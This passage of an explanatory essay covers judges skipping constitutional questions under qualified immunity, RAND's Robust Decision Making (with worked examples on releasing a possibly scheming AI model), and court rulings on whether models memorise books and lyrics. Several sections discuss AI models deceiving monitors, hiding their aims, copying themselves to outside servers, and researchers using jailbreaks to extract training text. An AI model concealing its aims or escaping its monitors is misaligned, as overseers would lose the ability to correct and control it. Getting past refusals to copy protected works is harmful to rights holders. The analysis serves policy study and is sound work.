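*The New Qualified Immunity* (Nielson and Walker, 2015) analysed more than 800 published and unpublished appeals court decisions from the period after *Pearson*. According to a review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss one another's work, courts skipped the constitutional question in less than 6% of cases while *Saucier* was in force and in about one in four afterwards, roughly the rate before *Saucier*. The rate fell when *Saucier*'s requirement began and rose again when it ended, so the requirement is the most likely explanation.

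Skipping one question in four is dangerous if courts repeatedly skip the same questions, perhaps because they are difficult or divisive. If courts skipped questions at random at that rate, a question that came up in three separate cases would go unanswered in all three only about once in 64 times. Nielson and Walker found that courts still decide constitutional questions most of the time, but may not be deciding certain types.

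Practice also varies by region. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, reached the constitutional question 57.6% of the time, compared with 37% for the Ninth Circuit, which covers much of the West. The Ninth found violations 16.4% of the time and the Fifth 1.3%. Because appeals courts tend to follow one another's decisions, a court that answers more of these questions may have more influence on how courts elsewhere interpret the Constitution.

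The effect of skipping on the answers that courts do give is less clear. Most of the additional rulings under *Saucier* went against the people claiming rights. In Hughes's samples, the share of dismissed claims in which the court found no violation rose from 36% in 1988 to 79% in 2005, while the share in which it found a violation but granted immunity rose from 5% to 19%. SCOTUSblog's *Guest Commentary* on *Pearson* therefore speculated that courts would make less constitutional law but that more of it would favour plaintiffs. But Nielson and Walker found that when courts did reach the constitutional question after *Pearson*, they seemed less likely to find a violation. The Jotwell review calls this troubling but warns against blaming *Pearson*, since judges may have become less receptive to broad claims of rights for other reasons.

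Some evidence suggests that judges use the choice strategically. In *Strategic Immunity*, a second article on the same set of decisions, Nielson and Walker (2016) reported that panels of only Republican appointees were more likely to use their discretion to find no violation, and panels of only Democratic appointees to recognise new rights. They also suggested that judges on a divided panel may skip a question because writing and answering dissents is unpleasant. If so, judges may be most likely to skip the questions they disagree about most, which are also the ones where officials most need guidance.

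A court can fail to settle a question even when it wants to. In 2003, a child protection worker and a deputy sheriff in Oregon interviewed a nine-year-old girl at school about suspected abuse, without a warrant or a parent's consent. The Ninth Circuit gave them immunity but chose to rule that the interview was unconstitutional, to guide other officials. The two officials appealed, and in *Camreta v. Greene* (2011) the U.S. Supreme Court held that officials who win on immunity may generally ask it to review such a ruling. The Court warned that skipping the constitutional question could leave standards of official conduct "permanently in limbo". But by then the girl was nearly 18 and had moved to Florida, so there was no longer a live dispute. The Court set aside the Ninth Circuit's constitutional ruling, which left it unsettled whether Oregon's social workers needed a warrant for such interviews.

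Nielson and Walker want the Supreme Court to require lower courts to explain why they decide or skip the constitutional question, much as courts already require government agencies to explain their decisions. They do not propose a return to *Saucier*. In Yale Journal on Regulation's *Administrative Law meets Qualified Immunity*, Nielson said that their review of nearly 1,500 claims suggested that courts rarely give reasons, but conceded that requiring them is "not a silver bullet", since judges could copy out a stock phrase.

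Readers often can't tell which question a court has answered, and a stated reason would at least make that clear. In *Unaccountable*, Tiezzi, McNamara and Pohl (2024) studied 5,526 immunity appeals for the Institute for Justice, a law firm that campaigns against qualified immunity. Experienced lawyers who read a sample of the opinions marked about one in four grants of immunity as unclear, usually because the court had blurred the two questions. In one case, police looking for a suspect had gone to the wrong apartment at night and shot dead the man who opened the door. The appeals court upheld their immunity in a single paragraph. The original judges explained their decision, in an opinion of about 7,000 words, only when colleagues published long dissents.

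## RAND's method for choosing policies without agreed forecasts

A judge can test a ruling against one disputed fact by assuming it and seeing whether the result changes. People who plan a region's water supply have to allow for many disputed quantities at once, such as future rainfall, population and prices, each of which could take a wide range of values. There are too many combinations to work through by hand, so Robust Decision Making (RDM), which researchers at RAND developed around 2000, uses a computer.

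Most policy analysis starts with a forecast and looks for the policy that suits it best. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, argue that this works if the forecast is accurate and uncontroversial. Otherwise, people may dispute the forecast instead of the policy, or choose a policy that fails when the future turns out differently. By contrast, Robust Decision Making (RDM) starts with a proposed policy and searches for the futures in which it would fail. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes the goal as managing uncertainty through the choice of action rather than relying on science to remove it.

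### The procedure

The participants first draw up four lists:

- the uncertainties, which they cannot control, such as rainfall
- the policy levers, meaning the actions they could take
- the relationships that connect actions and uncertainties to results, usually in the form of a computer model
- the measures of success, such as cost or the level of a reservoir

The analysis then goes through a cycle:

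1. Generate a large set of futures, each with its own combination of values for the uncertainties.
2. Run every policy through every future and record the results.
3. Find the conditions that distinguish the futures in which a policy fails from those in which it succeeds.
4. Revise the policy to deal with those conditions. This often means adding signposts, which are quantities to watch, and triggers, which are the values at which the policy changes.
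5. Test the revised policy, compare what it costs with what it prevents, and repeat until the participants settle on one.

Write V(*s*, *f*) for the performance of policy *s* in future *f*. The regret of the policy in that future is

R(*s*, *f*) = max V(*s*′, *f*) − V(*s*, *f*),

where the maximum is over all the policies *s*′ under consideration. Some analysts divide this by the best performance, which turns regret into a fraction. Another common score is the share of futures in which a policy meets a minimum standard *t*:

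Robustness(*s*) = (number of futures in which V(*s*, *f*) ≥ *t*) ÷ (total number of futures).

Analysts can also count the futures in which regret stays below some limit. RAND's researchers describe a robust policy as one with small regret over a wide range of plausible futures. In *Tough enough?*, the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) could find no rule for how small that regret must be, so presumably decision-makers have to choose the limit.

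The share rule can favor a different policy from minimax regret, the rule Savage preferred, which picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Suppose one policy has a regret of 60 in a single future out of 1,000 and no regret in the others, while a second has a regret of 50 in all of them. Minimax regret selects the second policy. If the limit is 40, the share rule selects the first, because its regret is within the limit in 999 futures and the second policy's never is. That choice is sensible if the bad future means an expensive reservoir, but much less so if it means a catastrophe.

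Info-gap theory, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed, starts from a best estimate and measures how wrong it can be before a policy's results become unacceptable. In the earlier release example, suppose the company puts the probability of scheming at 2% and requires an expected value of at least 60. Open release meets that requirement until the probability exceeds 4%, and monitored release meets it until about 21%, so info-gap theory favours monitored release. The margin is less reassuring if the 2% estimate was a guess. RDM does not need a starting estimate, but somebody still has to choose the range of futures.

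### Two water plans

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency's 2005 water plan for its part of Southern California did not account for climate change. Lempert and colleagues describe how RAND tested the plan in 200 futures. In about 120 of them, the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the agency's best estimate. This happened only when precipitation fell by 10% or more, the amount of it reaching the region's aquifers fell by 3% or more, and climate change reduced water imports more than expected.

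RAND then tried a version with the same early investments, in which the agency would compare projected supply and demand every five years and act if the gap grew too large. This reduced the number of expensive futures from about 120 to about 30. The agency chose a version that also included more early investment in recycling and in storing surplus water, which lowered the number to 25. Most of the improvement came from being ready to change the plan, but RAND assumed that the agency would notice the gap and act on it. Lempert and colleagues report that the analysis helped build support even among customers who doubted climate change.

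RAND's work on the Colorado River was much larger. The river supplies about 40 million people in the United States and Mexico. In 2010, seven US states and the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that manages the river's main dams, began studying whether the river could meet demand until 2060. The analysts combined 1,959 sequences of river flow with six projections of demand and two sets of operating assumptions, which gave 23,508 futures. Some of the flow sequences came from historical records, others from evidence of the ancient climate or from climate models.

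A simulation modeled the river and 12 reservoirs month by month in each future. One test was whether the flow from the upper states to the lower ones averaged at least 7.5 million acre-feet a year over ten years. (An acre-foot is the water needed to cover an acre to a depth of one foot.) Another was whether Lake Mead, the reservoir behind Hoover Dam, stayed above an elevation of 1,000 feet.

Existing management put the lower states at risk if the river's long-term flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year and the river also went through an eight-year drought averaging less than 13 million. The historical record already contained such conditions, so people could take the danger seriously without trusting a climate model.

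The participants put together four packages of remedies. The "reliability" and "environmental" packages reflected different priorities. The "inclusive" package contained every remedy in either of those, and the "common" package contained only the remedies in both. Under each package, a simulated manager checked the two main reservoirs and the previous five years of flow every year, and adopted the package's next remedy when the readings fell too low.

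In futures with declining supply, the inclusive and reliability packages did the most to keep Lake Mead from falling critically low, but they cost $5.5 billion to $7.5 billion a year. The environmental package cost $4.75 billion to $5.25 billion and protected the lake less well. The common package, which contained what most participants could agree on, kept costs down but had less potential to prevent shortages. Considering only measures that everyone already accepts can leave out those needed in the worst futures.

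The region went ahead with the options with the least regret. *New Colorado River Basin Study Examines Tremendous Challenges of the Coming 50 Years* (Groves, Fischbach and Bloom, 2012) lists conservation in cities and on farms and groundwater desalination among the options that were consistently effective. But in follow-up work, Bloom found that if a severe decline in flow had a probability of about 30%, all the study's remedies together would probably be insufficient, and the region would need something more drastic, such as water markets or new technology.

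The drought came almost immediately, and from 2012 to 2021 the river's flow averaged 11.8 million acre-feet a year, the lowest ten-year average on record. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026) acknowledges that the measures of the past two decades were not robust enough to stop the reservoirs from falling. RDM had identified the kind of drought in which existing management would fail, but the region still had to take large enough measures in response.

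The Bureau of Reclamation used similar methods to compare rules for operating the reservoirs after 2026. Its *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026) describes 1,200 futures, made by combining 400 flow sequences with three starting reservoir levels. Each plan's score is the percentage of futures in which it meets a goal, such as keeping Lake Powell, the other main reservoir, above 3,500 feet in every month. One plan, which ties releases from Lake Powell to recent flows, would probably miss that goal in any ten-year drought with flows averaging below 11.9 million acre-feet a year, such as a repeat of 2012 to 2021.

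By November 2025, 791 people had registered to use an online version of the analysis. The seven states still did not agree on long-term rules, so Reclamation proposed a ten-year framework under which it would issue new operating rules about every two years. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026) announced the first set in August 2026. The states can use a simulation to see what each plan would do to the reservoirs, but they still have to decide who will give up water.

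### Does counting futures bring probabilities back?

People use RDM because they can't agree on how probable the futures are. Yet a score such as "56% of futures" gives every future the same weight, which looks very much like treating them all as equally probable. Mogensen and Thorstad note that Lempert has cited as an inspiration a rule by Martin Starr, which explicitly gives equal weight to every possible assignment of probabilities. They also cite a 1972 paper on planning, which acknowledges that its measure of robustness is equivalent to treating all outcomes as equally likely and counting each as simply a success or a failure.

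The release example shows why this matters. If *p* is the probability of scheming and *m* is the probability that the monitors miss a scheming model, which again costs 900, the expected value of monitored release is

90 − *p*(140 + 850*m*).

Suppose the standard is an expected value of at least zero, which makes monitored release no worse than withholding. An analyst tests five values of *p*, from 10% to 50%, and five values of *m*, from 0% to 40%, in steps of ten points. Monitored release meets the standard in 14 of the 25 combinations, or 56%. A more pessimistic analyst extends *m* to 100% in the same steps, and monitored release passes in 18 of 55 combinations, or 33%. The score fell because the second analyst tested a wider range of *m*, although neither analyst had learned anything new about the model.

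In *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026), the Bureau of Reclamation says it removed 996 very wet sequences from a pool of 5,600 before sampling from it, because it considered the high flows dubious and did not want them to make the final set wetter. That may be good hydrology, but it is hard to judge a set of futures too wet without some view of how wet the future is likely to be.

One reply is that RDM is only meant to help people understand a decision. Lempert and three co-authors wrote in 2006 that the method "does not determine the best strategy" but reduces a complicated problem to a few trade-offs. Mogensen and Thorstad answer that any such tool must rest on some assumption about what makes a decision good, because otherwise there would be no basis for choosing which information to emphasise. Reclamation similarly uses its scores to rank plans, not to estimate their chances of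 success. But the ranking can also depend on which futures are included, since adding wet futures favours plans that fail only in droughts.

Mogensen and Thorstad offer a more philosophical defence, which applies when analysts use RDM with a set of probability distributions instead of a set of futures. Some philosophers think that when the evidence is vague, a rational person's opinion is vague too, and only a set of distributions can represent it. If no distribution in the set is the correct one, the share of them that favours a policy is not the probability that the policy is right. However, RDM's advocates often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that a correct distribution exists. The defence also doesn't help analysts who count futures, as most do, because exactly one of those futures will happen.

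The best reply is to rely less on the count and more on the conditions under which a policy fails. Both analysts in the release example would agree that monitored release fails once *p* exceeds 40% if the monitors miss one scheming model in ten, and once *p* exceeds about 19% if they miss four in ten. Extending the range does not move those boundaries. Reclamation also reports how its plans perform in each of four categories of dryness, so a reader who expects drought can ignore the wetter ones. In a complicated simulation, though, the boundary may still depend a little on the count. Reclamation sets its boundaries so that about 90% of the futures on the safe side meet the goal, so a different selection of futures could shift them.

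Sometimes people can choose a policy once they know which assumptions would change the choice. In 2007, when Congress was considering whether to renew federal terrorism insurance, the Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office estimated that it would cost taxpayers money, assuming that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. Lempert and colleagues report that RAND varied 17 assumptions over thousands of runs and found that the insurance would save money at almost any other level of compensation. People therefore only had to judge whether a future Congress would really pay nothing, without predicting exactly what it would do.

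### Why "good enough" instead of "best"?

Starr's rule counts how often a policy is the best, while RDM usually counts how often it is good enough. Mogensen and Thorstad defend RDM's approach by comparing it to an election in which each probability distribution is a voter. Each voter names a single favourite under Starr's rule but approves every acceptable policy under RDM's.

Suppose 60% of voters favour a carbon tax combined with subsidies for clean technology, and 40% favour the tax alone. The combined policy wins. But if an analyst divides it into a version with generous subsidies and a version with modest ones, and its supporters split evenly, each version gets 30% and the tax alone wins. This wouldn't happen if voters could approve both versions. The problem is serious for policy analysis because an analyst can divide almost any policy into as many versions as they like.

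This defence requires a fixed standard of "good enough", and RDM's usual standard, low regret, is not fixed. Suppose an agency permits any release with a regret of no more than 60. Monitored release passes, because its largest regret is 50. The company then finds that it could keep the model in the laboratory and study it, which would gain 20 units if the model schemes and nothing if it does not. The best available payoff if the model schemes rises from 0 to 20, so monitored release now has a regret of 70 and no longer passes. The release is no more dangerous than before, and a rule that allows losses of up to 60 units would still permit it.

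Lempert, Popper and their RAND colleague Steven Bankes preferred regret because decision-makers want choices that in retrospect "will not appear foolish compared to available alternatives". That wish is reasonable, especially for an official who may have to explain the choice to a parliament. Mogensen and Thorstad think it matters less than avoiding the voting problem. They add that regret is a poor measure of catastrophe. If global warming made the Earth uninhabitable and nobody could have prevented it, every policy would have had zero regret.

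A fixed standard is therefore better suited to rules about severe harm from AI. But it doesn't always determine which policy to choose, because several policies may meet it, or none. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest treating it as a minimum requirement and using other grounds, such as dominance, to choose among the policies that pass. They also admit that some other voting method, without a threshold, might be better than approval voting. Experience can't settle the matter yet, because RDM is about 25 years old and its users often plan for 50 years or more. Studies so far have therefore mostly examined how people use and perceive the method.

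### A registry of responses to AI failures

*Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) makes a general case for these methods at a time when some kind of societal transformation is inevitable and experts and decision-makers are sure to be surprised. Relying on predictions in such conditions can undermine trust, so Lempert recommends using several models, learning over time and working out robust policies with the people affected.

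The safety policies of AI companies already contain something like RDM's triggers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a developer must strengthen its safeguards or hold back a model. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) considers these triggers clear and useful, but argues that they control what one company releases and do little to coordinate a response if prevention fails. If a model copied itself to outside servers but could not improve itself further, the developer, the cloud provider and the government would each have to decide how dangerous this was, possibly without knowing what the others intended to do.

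Mengesha argues that preparing for failure benefits everyone, but the burden falls on whoever slows down or pays for emergency capacity. Vague plans also leave a company more room to bargain with regulators and competitors.

The proposed solution is a Scenario Response Registry run by a public authority. An independent panel would write a set of scenarios. AI developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would then file standardised plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had committed. The authority would look for gaps and conflicting plans. Good plans could earn lighter regulation or access to public computing power, and a company might forfeit a bond if it failed to act under the conditions set out in its own plan. The authority and the organisations involved could be the only ones allowed to see the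 plans.

The registry would not require its members to agree on how likely a disaster is. A company that considers a model's escape almost impossible can still say what it would do if one happened, and it loses little by saying so if it is right. Filing a plan therefore makes sense whichever side is right about the probability. But the emergency capacity behind the plan may be expensive, and whether to pay for that does depend on the probability.

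The evidence for the registry is indirect. Mengesha cites experiments in which players had to contribute to a common fund to avert a climate disaster, and cooperation collapsed when they did not know where the danger point was. Members of a registry would learn one another's plans, but not where the danger point is. Mengesha also expects problems in practice. The panel might choose the wrong scenarios, companies might file plans they had no ability or intention to carry out, and everyone might mistake a filed plan for real preparation.

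The usefulness of the plans would depend largely on how specific they were. Under the Bureau of Reclamation's new framework for the Colorado River, a forecast that Lake Powell will fall below 3,500 feet leads to a consultation about further action. If a cloud company's plan promised only to consult, the others would learn little about what it would do.

### What a model of scheming would need

Mengesha recommends RDM for AI governance but does not apply it. The paper contains no simulation, set of futures or regret scores, so it does not show that any AI policy is robust. A full RDM analysis of a policy on scheming would need all three, and the simulation would be the hardest to produce.

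An analysis of AI oversight using RAND's method would have to treat scheming as several uncertainties, with separate values for the model's aims, its tendency to act on them and its ability to conceal them. Each combination would be a different future, and a safeguard that works in one might be useless in another.

The signposts are a bigger problem, because a scheming model, unlike a reservoir, would try to mislead the people measuring it. The simulation would need to raise the miss rate *m* as the model gets better at concealment, or the adaptive plans would look much safer than they are. In the release example, if *p* is 20%, monitored release is better than withholding only while *m* stays below about 36%. Ten monitors would also not be ten independent checks if they were all copies of the suspected model, since they might all miss the same thing.

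The simulation also has to represent how the developer's actions change the model. Each future should be a claim about how models respond to those actions, such as "retraining removes hidden aims" or "retraining improves concealment", because the developer's choice doesn't affect whether such a claim is true. "Schemes" and "does not scheme" don't work as futures because retraining could change whether a model schemes.

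If *p* is 20% and *m* is 10%, monitored release has an expected value of 45. Suppose retraining halves *p* to 10% but raises *m*. If retraining costs nothing, it is worthwhile only if *m* stays below about 36%. Above that level, the danger from undetected schemers outweighs the benefit of having fewer schemers.

Lake Mead's water level falls over months and years, which gives its managers time to respond. An AI developer might have only hours, and if other people already have copies of the model, the developer may be unable to withdraw them. The simulation has to include the delay between the first sign of trouble and an effective response, and the harm the model could do during that delay.

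Finally, analysts have to choose a range for each uncertainty. For the Colorado, they had more than a century of flow records and evidence of much older droughts. Scheming has no comparable record, so the percentage of futures in which a policy succeeds would mostly reflect the analyst's choice of range. A boundary would be more useful. If a developer and its critics accept the payoffs above and put *p* at 20%, they can stop arguing about whether the model schemes and investigate whether its monitors would miss more than 36% of scheming models.

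## Copyright rulings on whether models store books and songs

Judges have had to rule on what AI models contain while experts disagreed about it. Lemley and Cooper count more than a hundred pending lawsuits claiming that generative AI infringes copyright. In many of them, the authors who sued say the model holds copies of their work, and the developer replies that it holds only statistical patterns. In June 2025, a California court decided such a case without settling that dispute. Courts in London and Munich made findings about it a week apart that November and reached opposite results.

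### Measuring memorisation

Researchers measure memorisation by trying to extract training text. They usually give the model a passage from a book and check whether it continues the passage word for word.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives every possible next token a probability. Researchers who have the model's parameters can therefore calculate how likely it is to produce the real continuation. For a continuation of 50 tokens, that probability is the product

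*p* = P(*t*₁ | passage) × P(*t*₂ | passage, *t*₁) × … × P(*t*₅₀ | passage, *t*₁, …, *t*₄₉).

For *p* to reach 50%, the model has to give each of the 50 correct tokens a probability of about 98.6% on average. A model that guessed each token correctly half the time would produce the whole continuation about once in a quadrillion attempts. A high *p* is therefore very hard to explain as luck. A low *p* is harder to interpret because a user can keep trying. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so a passage with a *p* of 1% has a 63% chance of appearing within 100 attempts.

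Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, made this calculation throughout 200 books for 14 models whose parameters anyone can download. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 42% of the first Harry Potter novel well enough to reproduce 50-token passages at least half the time. The figure was 4.4% for an earlier Llama model of similar size. Llama 3.1 70B's figure was 0.13% for *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel by Richard Kadrey, who was suing Meta. The largest models had not memorised most of the books.

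Whether a model stores a book therefore depends on the model and the book, so a plaintiff can't prove much about one novel by extracting another.

Commercial developers usually keep their models' parameters secret and add safeguards against copying, so outsiders have to test the models with prompts. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried this on four commercial models from 2025. They first asked each model to continue a short passage, then kept asking for more. Two models refused until the researchers used a jailbreak, a prompt altered to get past refusals. The table shows how much of the first Harry Potter novel they recovered in long, nearly verbatim stretches.

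| Model | Jailbreak needed? | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% |

These figures can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers used different settings for each one. The low figure for GPT-4.1 is also weak evidence that it had memorised little, since the model eventually refused to continue. Although extraction can show that a text is recoverable, a failed attempt may show only that the safeguards worked.

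Cooper worked on both studies, and Lemley worked on the first. Lemley has also disclosed past work for AI companies in several of the lawsuits, including the one against Anthropic. This gives some reassurance that the findings on open models are not simply an argument for the plaintiffs.

### Bartz v. Anthropic

Anthropic trained the models behind its chatbot Claude on a large collection of books. It had bought and scanned some and downloaded others from pirate sites. Three authors sued, arguing among other things that training had left "compressed" copies of their books inside the finished models.

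In the *Order on Fair Use* (2025), Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California assumed that the models stored copies of the books they were trained on. He quoted an exhibit on how much they had memorised ("A LOT, like A LOT"), but held that using the books for training was transformative regardless, "spectacularly so". A transformative use gives a work a new purpose, which counts towards fair use, the American defence that excuses some unauthorised copying. Alsup added that if training reasonably required copies inside the model, those copies served the same transformative use.

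Alsup had to make this assumption because Anthropic had asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, and so could rely only on undisputed facts or on inferences that favoured the authors. He ruled for Anthropic on training even though he also assumed, for the same reason, that Anthropic had picked their books for the quality of the writing, that AI would produce an explosion of competing works, and that a market in training licences could develop.

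The software around the model mattered more. It filtered what users typed and what the model sent back, and the authors did not claim that any infringing text had ever reached a user. Alsup relied on this in three of the four factors that American courts weigh in deciding fair use:

- On the purpose of the use, he compared the filters to the limits that kept Google's book search from becoming a way to read whole books.
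- On the amount copied, he held that what counts is how much becomes available to the public as a substitute for the original.
- On the market for the books, he found that the training copies had not displaced sales in any way the law recognises, since readers got neither copies nor close imitations.

The remaining factor, the nature of the works, went against Anthropic because the books were expressive.

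Alsup could rule without establishing what the parameters contained, because both sides accepted that the model had produced no infringing output. He warned that if it had, the authors "would have a different case".

Another author might now be able to bring that case. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already on the market when Alsup ruled, and Ahmed and colleagues later extracted almost an entire novel from it. Their result does not contradict the ruling, because they needed a jailbreak and the novel was not one of the plaintiffs' books. But it makes the filters look less dependable than they do in the order. In 2023, Ippolito and colleagues built a filter that blocked every exact match with the training text, but found that users could get around it by slightly changing the style of their prompts.

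The ruling is also of limited use to companies that publish their models' parameters. Anyone who downloads a model can run it without the developer's filter, and the authors' case did not involve giving copies of the model to the public.

Anthropic had also downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books and planned to keep them "forever", whether or not it used them for training. Alsup held that building this permanent library was a separate use from training, and that none of the four fair-use factors excused it. He ordered a trial on the pirated library and the damages. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 books. The company had won on training even though Alsup assumed the disputed fact against it, and the settlement was over downloads it did not deny making. Because the case settled, no appeals court reviewed the ruling on training.

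Other American judges don't have to follow Alsup's ruling. Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court also found for the developer, but criticised Alsup for dismissing the harm that large numbers of AI-written books could do to the market. Meta won largely because the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence of that harm. Under Chhabria's approach, a filter that blocked all copied text would not be enough to rule out the harm, since a new book can compete with an old one without copying it.

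Alsup had also set his case apart from a Delaware ruling against ROSS Intelligence, which trained a legal search tool on a competitor's material, because that tool did not generate new writing. According to The Rio Times's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026), a federal appeals court upheld the result against ROSS in September 2026 and drew the same distinction. Alsup's reasoning therefore still stands, though it has not been tested.

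### The Munich rulings

GEMA, which collects royalties for composers and lyricists in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. ChatGPT produced large parts of the lyrics in response to simple requests. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), OpenAI replied that its models do not store specific training data but reflect patterns learned from the whole dataset.

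The Munich court couldn't easily avoid deciding whether the model contained copies of the lyrics. Germany has no general fair-use defence, so the judges could not assume a copy and then excuse it on the ground that training was transformative. The nearest equivalent was an exception for text and data mining, meaning the automated analysis of large amounts of material. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that the court thought this exception clearly did not apply. The court read it as covering the copies a developer makes while preparing data for analysis, but not texts that remain reproducible in the model afterwards, so OpenAI would lose if the model held the lyrics.

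LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025) compared the original lyrics with what the chatbot produced from simple prompts, and concluded that the model had memorised them because they were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. The court held that memorisation is legally a reproduction, because the work has a physical form in the model and people can perceive it indirectly by prompting. According to the law firm CMS, it made no difference that the lyrics existed only as probability values spread over many parameters.

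The extraction calculations support the court's view that the matches were not coincidental. They don't resolve Wyczik's objection in *Lost in (incidental) memorization* that a model's ability to reproduce a text does not prove that the model stores it. Wyczik thinks the ruling stretches "reproduction" too far and undermines the text and data mining exception. A pianist who can play a sonata from memory has not stored a score in any sense that copyright recognises. But a model can be copied onto another server, unlike a pianist's memory, so the court's comparison with ordinary digital storage also has some merit.

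According to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to stop storing them on any infrastructure in Germany. OpenAI appealed to the Higher Regional Court in Munich, and Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* listed the appeal as pending in August 2026.

By then the same Munich judges had gone further, ruling on 31 July 2026 for GEMA against Suno, an American company whose model generates music. Suno denied that its model contained any training data. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which also discard some of the original and still count as copies. GEMA's team had entered some prompts more than 100 times to get a match. The judges did not hold this against GEMA, because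 the prompts were simple and gave only the lyrics and a musical style.

The number of attempts needed to extract a passage from a model matters a good deal. A determined plaintiff can recover a passage that appears once in 100 attempts, but an ordinary user would probably never see it. The Munich court appears to have given more weight to what the prompts contained than to how often GEMA had to use them.

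The German judges in the Suno case also had to apply American law, because Suno had trained its model in the United States and claimed fair use there. This makes their ruling especially useful to compare with Alsup's. According to SKW Schwarz, the court found that all four factors counted against Suno. On the first, it held that Suno had not transformed the originals, because its recordings closely resembled them. Alsup had found for Anthropic on the understanding that no such close copies had reached users, so the two decisions conflict less than their results suggest. The source of the music probably mattered too, since the court found that Suno had taken the songs from YouTube by getting around its download restrictions.

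But the German part of the order did not depend on fair use. According to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty*, Suno must stop storing the six works in the model's parameters and stop offering that model in Germany. The judgment is not final.

### Getty Images v. Stability AI

The photo licensing company Getty Images sued Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion, in London. Getty dropped two of its main claims during the trial because it lacked evidence that Stability had trained the model in the United Kingdom and because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced the images Getty complained about.

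That left a claim that Stability had brought an "infringing copy" into the country, in the form of the model itself. In November 2025, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith of the English High Court held that the finished model did not store any of Getty's photographs and so was not an infringing copy. (Getty did win a narrow trade mark claim over images that reproduced its watermarks.)

Getty argued that the model could be an infringing copy even if it did not store the photographs. Under the British statute, an imported article can be an infringing copy if making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright, and Stability had copied photographs to make the model. The judge held that an infringing copy must at least be a copy, and that a model that had learned from the photographs without ever containing them was not one.

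The Freelance says that the Suno ruling directly contradicts the Getty ruling. They do conflict, but less than it seems, because the courts considered different models and different evidence. GEMA showed the Munich judges output that matched particular songs. Getty had dropped its claim about output, so it no longer relied on such matches. Language models memorise books unevenly, so it would not be surprising if one model held several famous songs and another held none of the photographs in a particular lawsuit.

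Getty appealed in 2026 over the imported model. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* warns that the appeal won't provide a complete answer. For example, the Court of Appeal can't decide whether training in the United Kingdom would have been lawful, because Getty dropped that claim.

The European Union's highest court may also leave the matter open. A Hungarian publisher, Like Company, claims that Google used its articles to train its Gemini models and reproduced them in the chatbot's answers. On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the court not to answer the questions about training (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). He considered them hypothetical because nothing supported the assumption that Google had used those articles for training. He still concluded that training involves acts of reproduction, but stressed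 that some of his views were provisional. An Advocate General's opinion does not bind the court, but if the court follows this one, German judges will not get the clarification that the Munich court had expected from the case.

### One filter under four rules

Suppose a developer obtains its training material lawfully and installs a filter that always stops its service from returning copyrighted text. The table shows whether the developer would still be liable for the model itself.

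| Rule | Model holds a copy | Model holds no copy |
|---|---|---|
| Alsup: training is fair use if nothing infringing reaches users | Not liable | Not liable |
| Munich: a text that can be reproduced from the model is a copy | Liable | Not liable |
| English High Court: an imported model infringes only if it has contained a copy | Probably liable | Not liable |
| Getty's argument: copying in the course of making the model is enough | Liable | Liable |

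What the model contains matters only under the two middle rules. The first and last rules both make the technical dispute irrelevant, but they give opposite answers. Under the first, the developer can ignore research on memorisation as long as the filter works. Under the last, neither the filter nor a favourable finding would help the developer.

A developer whose decision table had only two states, "the model holds copies" and "the model does not", would see that the filter was safe in both under Alsup's rule. That would be right for California, but the developer would miss the risk in Munich. The table also has to include any legal rule that might apply, just as Savage's cook had to list the possibility that one rotten egg does not spoil an omelet.

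A developer can partly control whether the German rule applies to its model, though not what the model contains. It can avoid some German liability by keeping the model off German servers and not offering it to German customers. Training the model elsewhere is not enough. According to Bristows' *GEMA v Suno*, the ruling in that case was the first in Europe to hold that training done entirely outside the EU can still lead to German copyright liability.

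A filter might help a developer in Munich by hiding evidence that its model stores lyrics. GEMA proved that the models held the lyrics by getting them out with simple prompts. If a filter had blocked those answers, the lyrics would still have been in the model and the developer would have been just as liable, but GEMA would have struggled to prove it without access to the parameters. A court could remove this advantage by ordering the developer to let an expert test the model without the filter.

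Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to take a functional approach, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. They consider this the most likely reading of current law but unsatisfying as policy. It would also leave unclear whether filters matter. Extracting a novel may be straightforward for someone who has the parameters and nearly impossible for someone using the filtered service, and a judge would have to decide whose access to consider.

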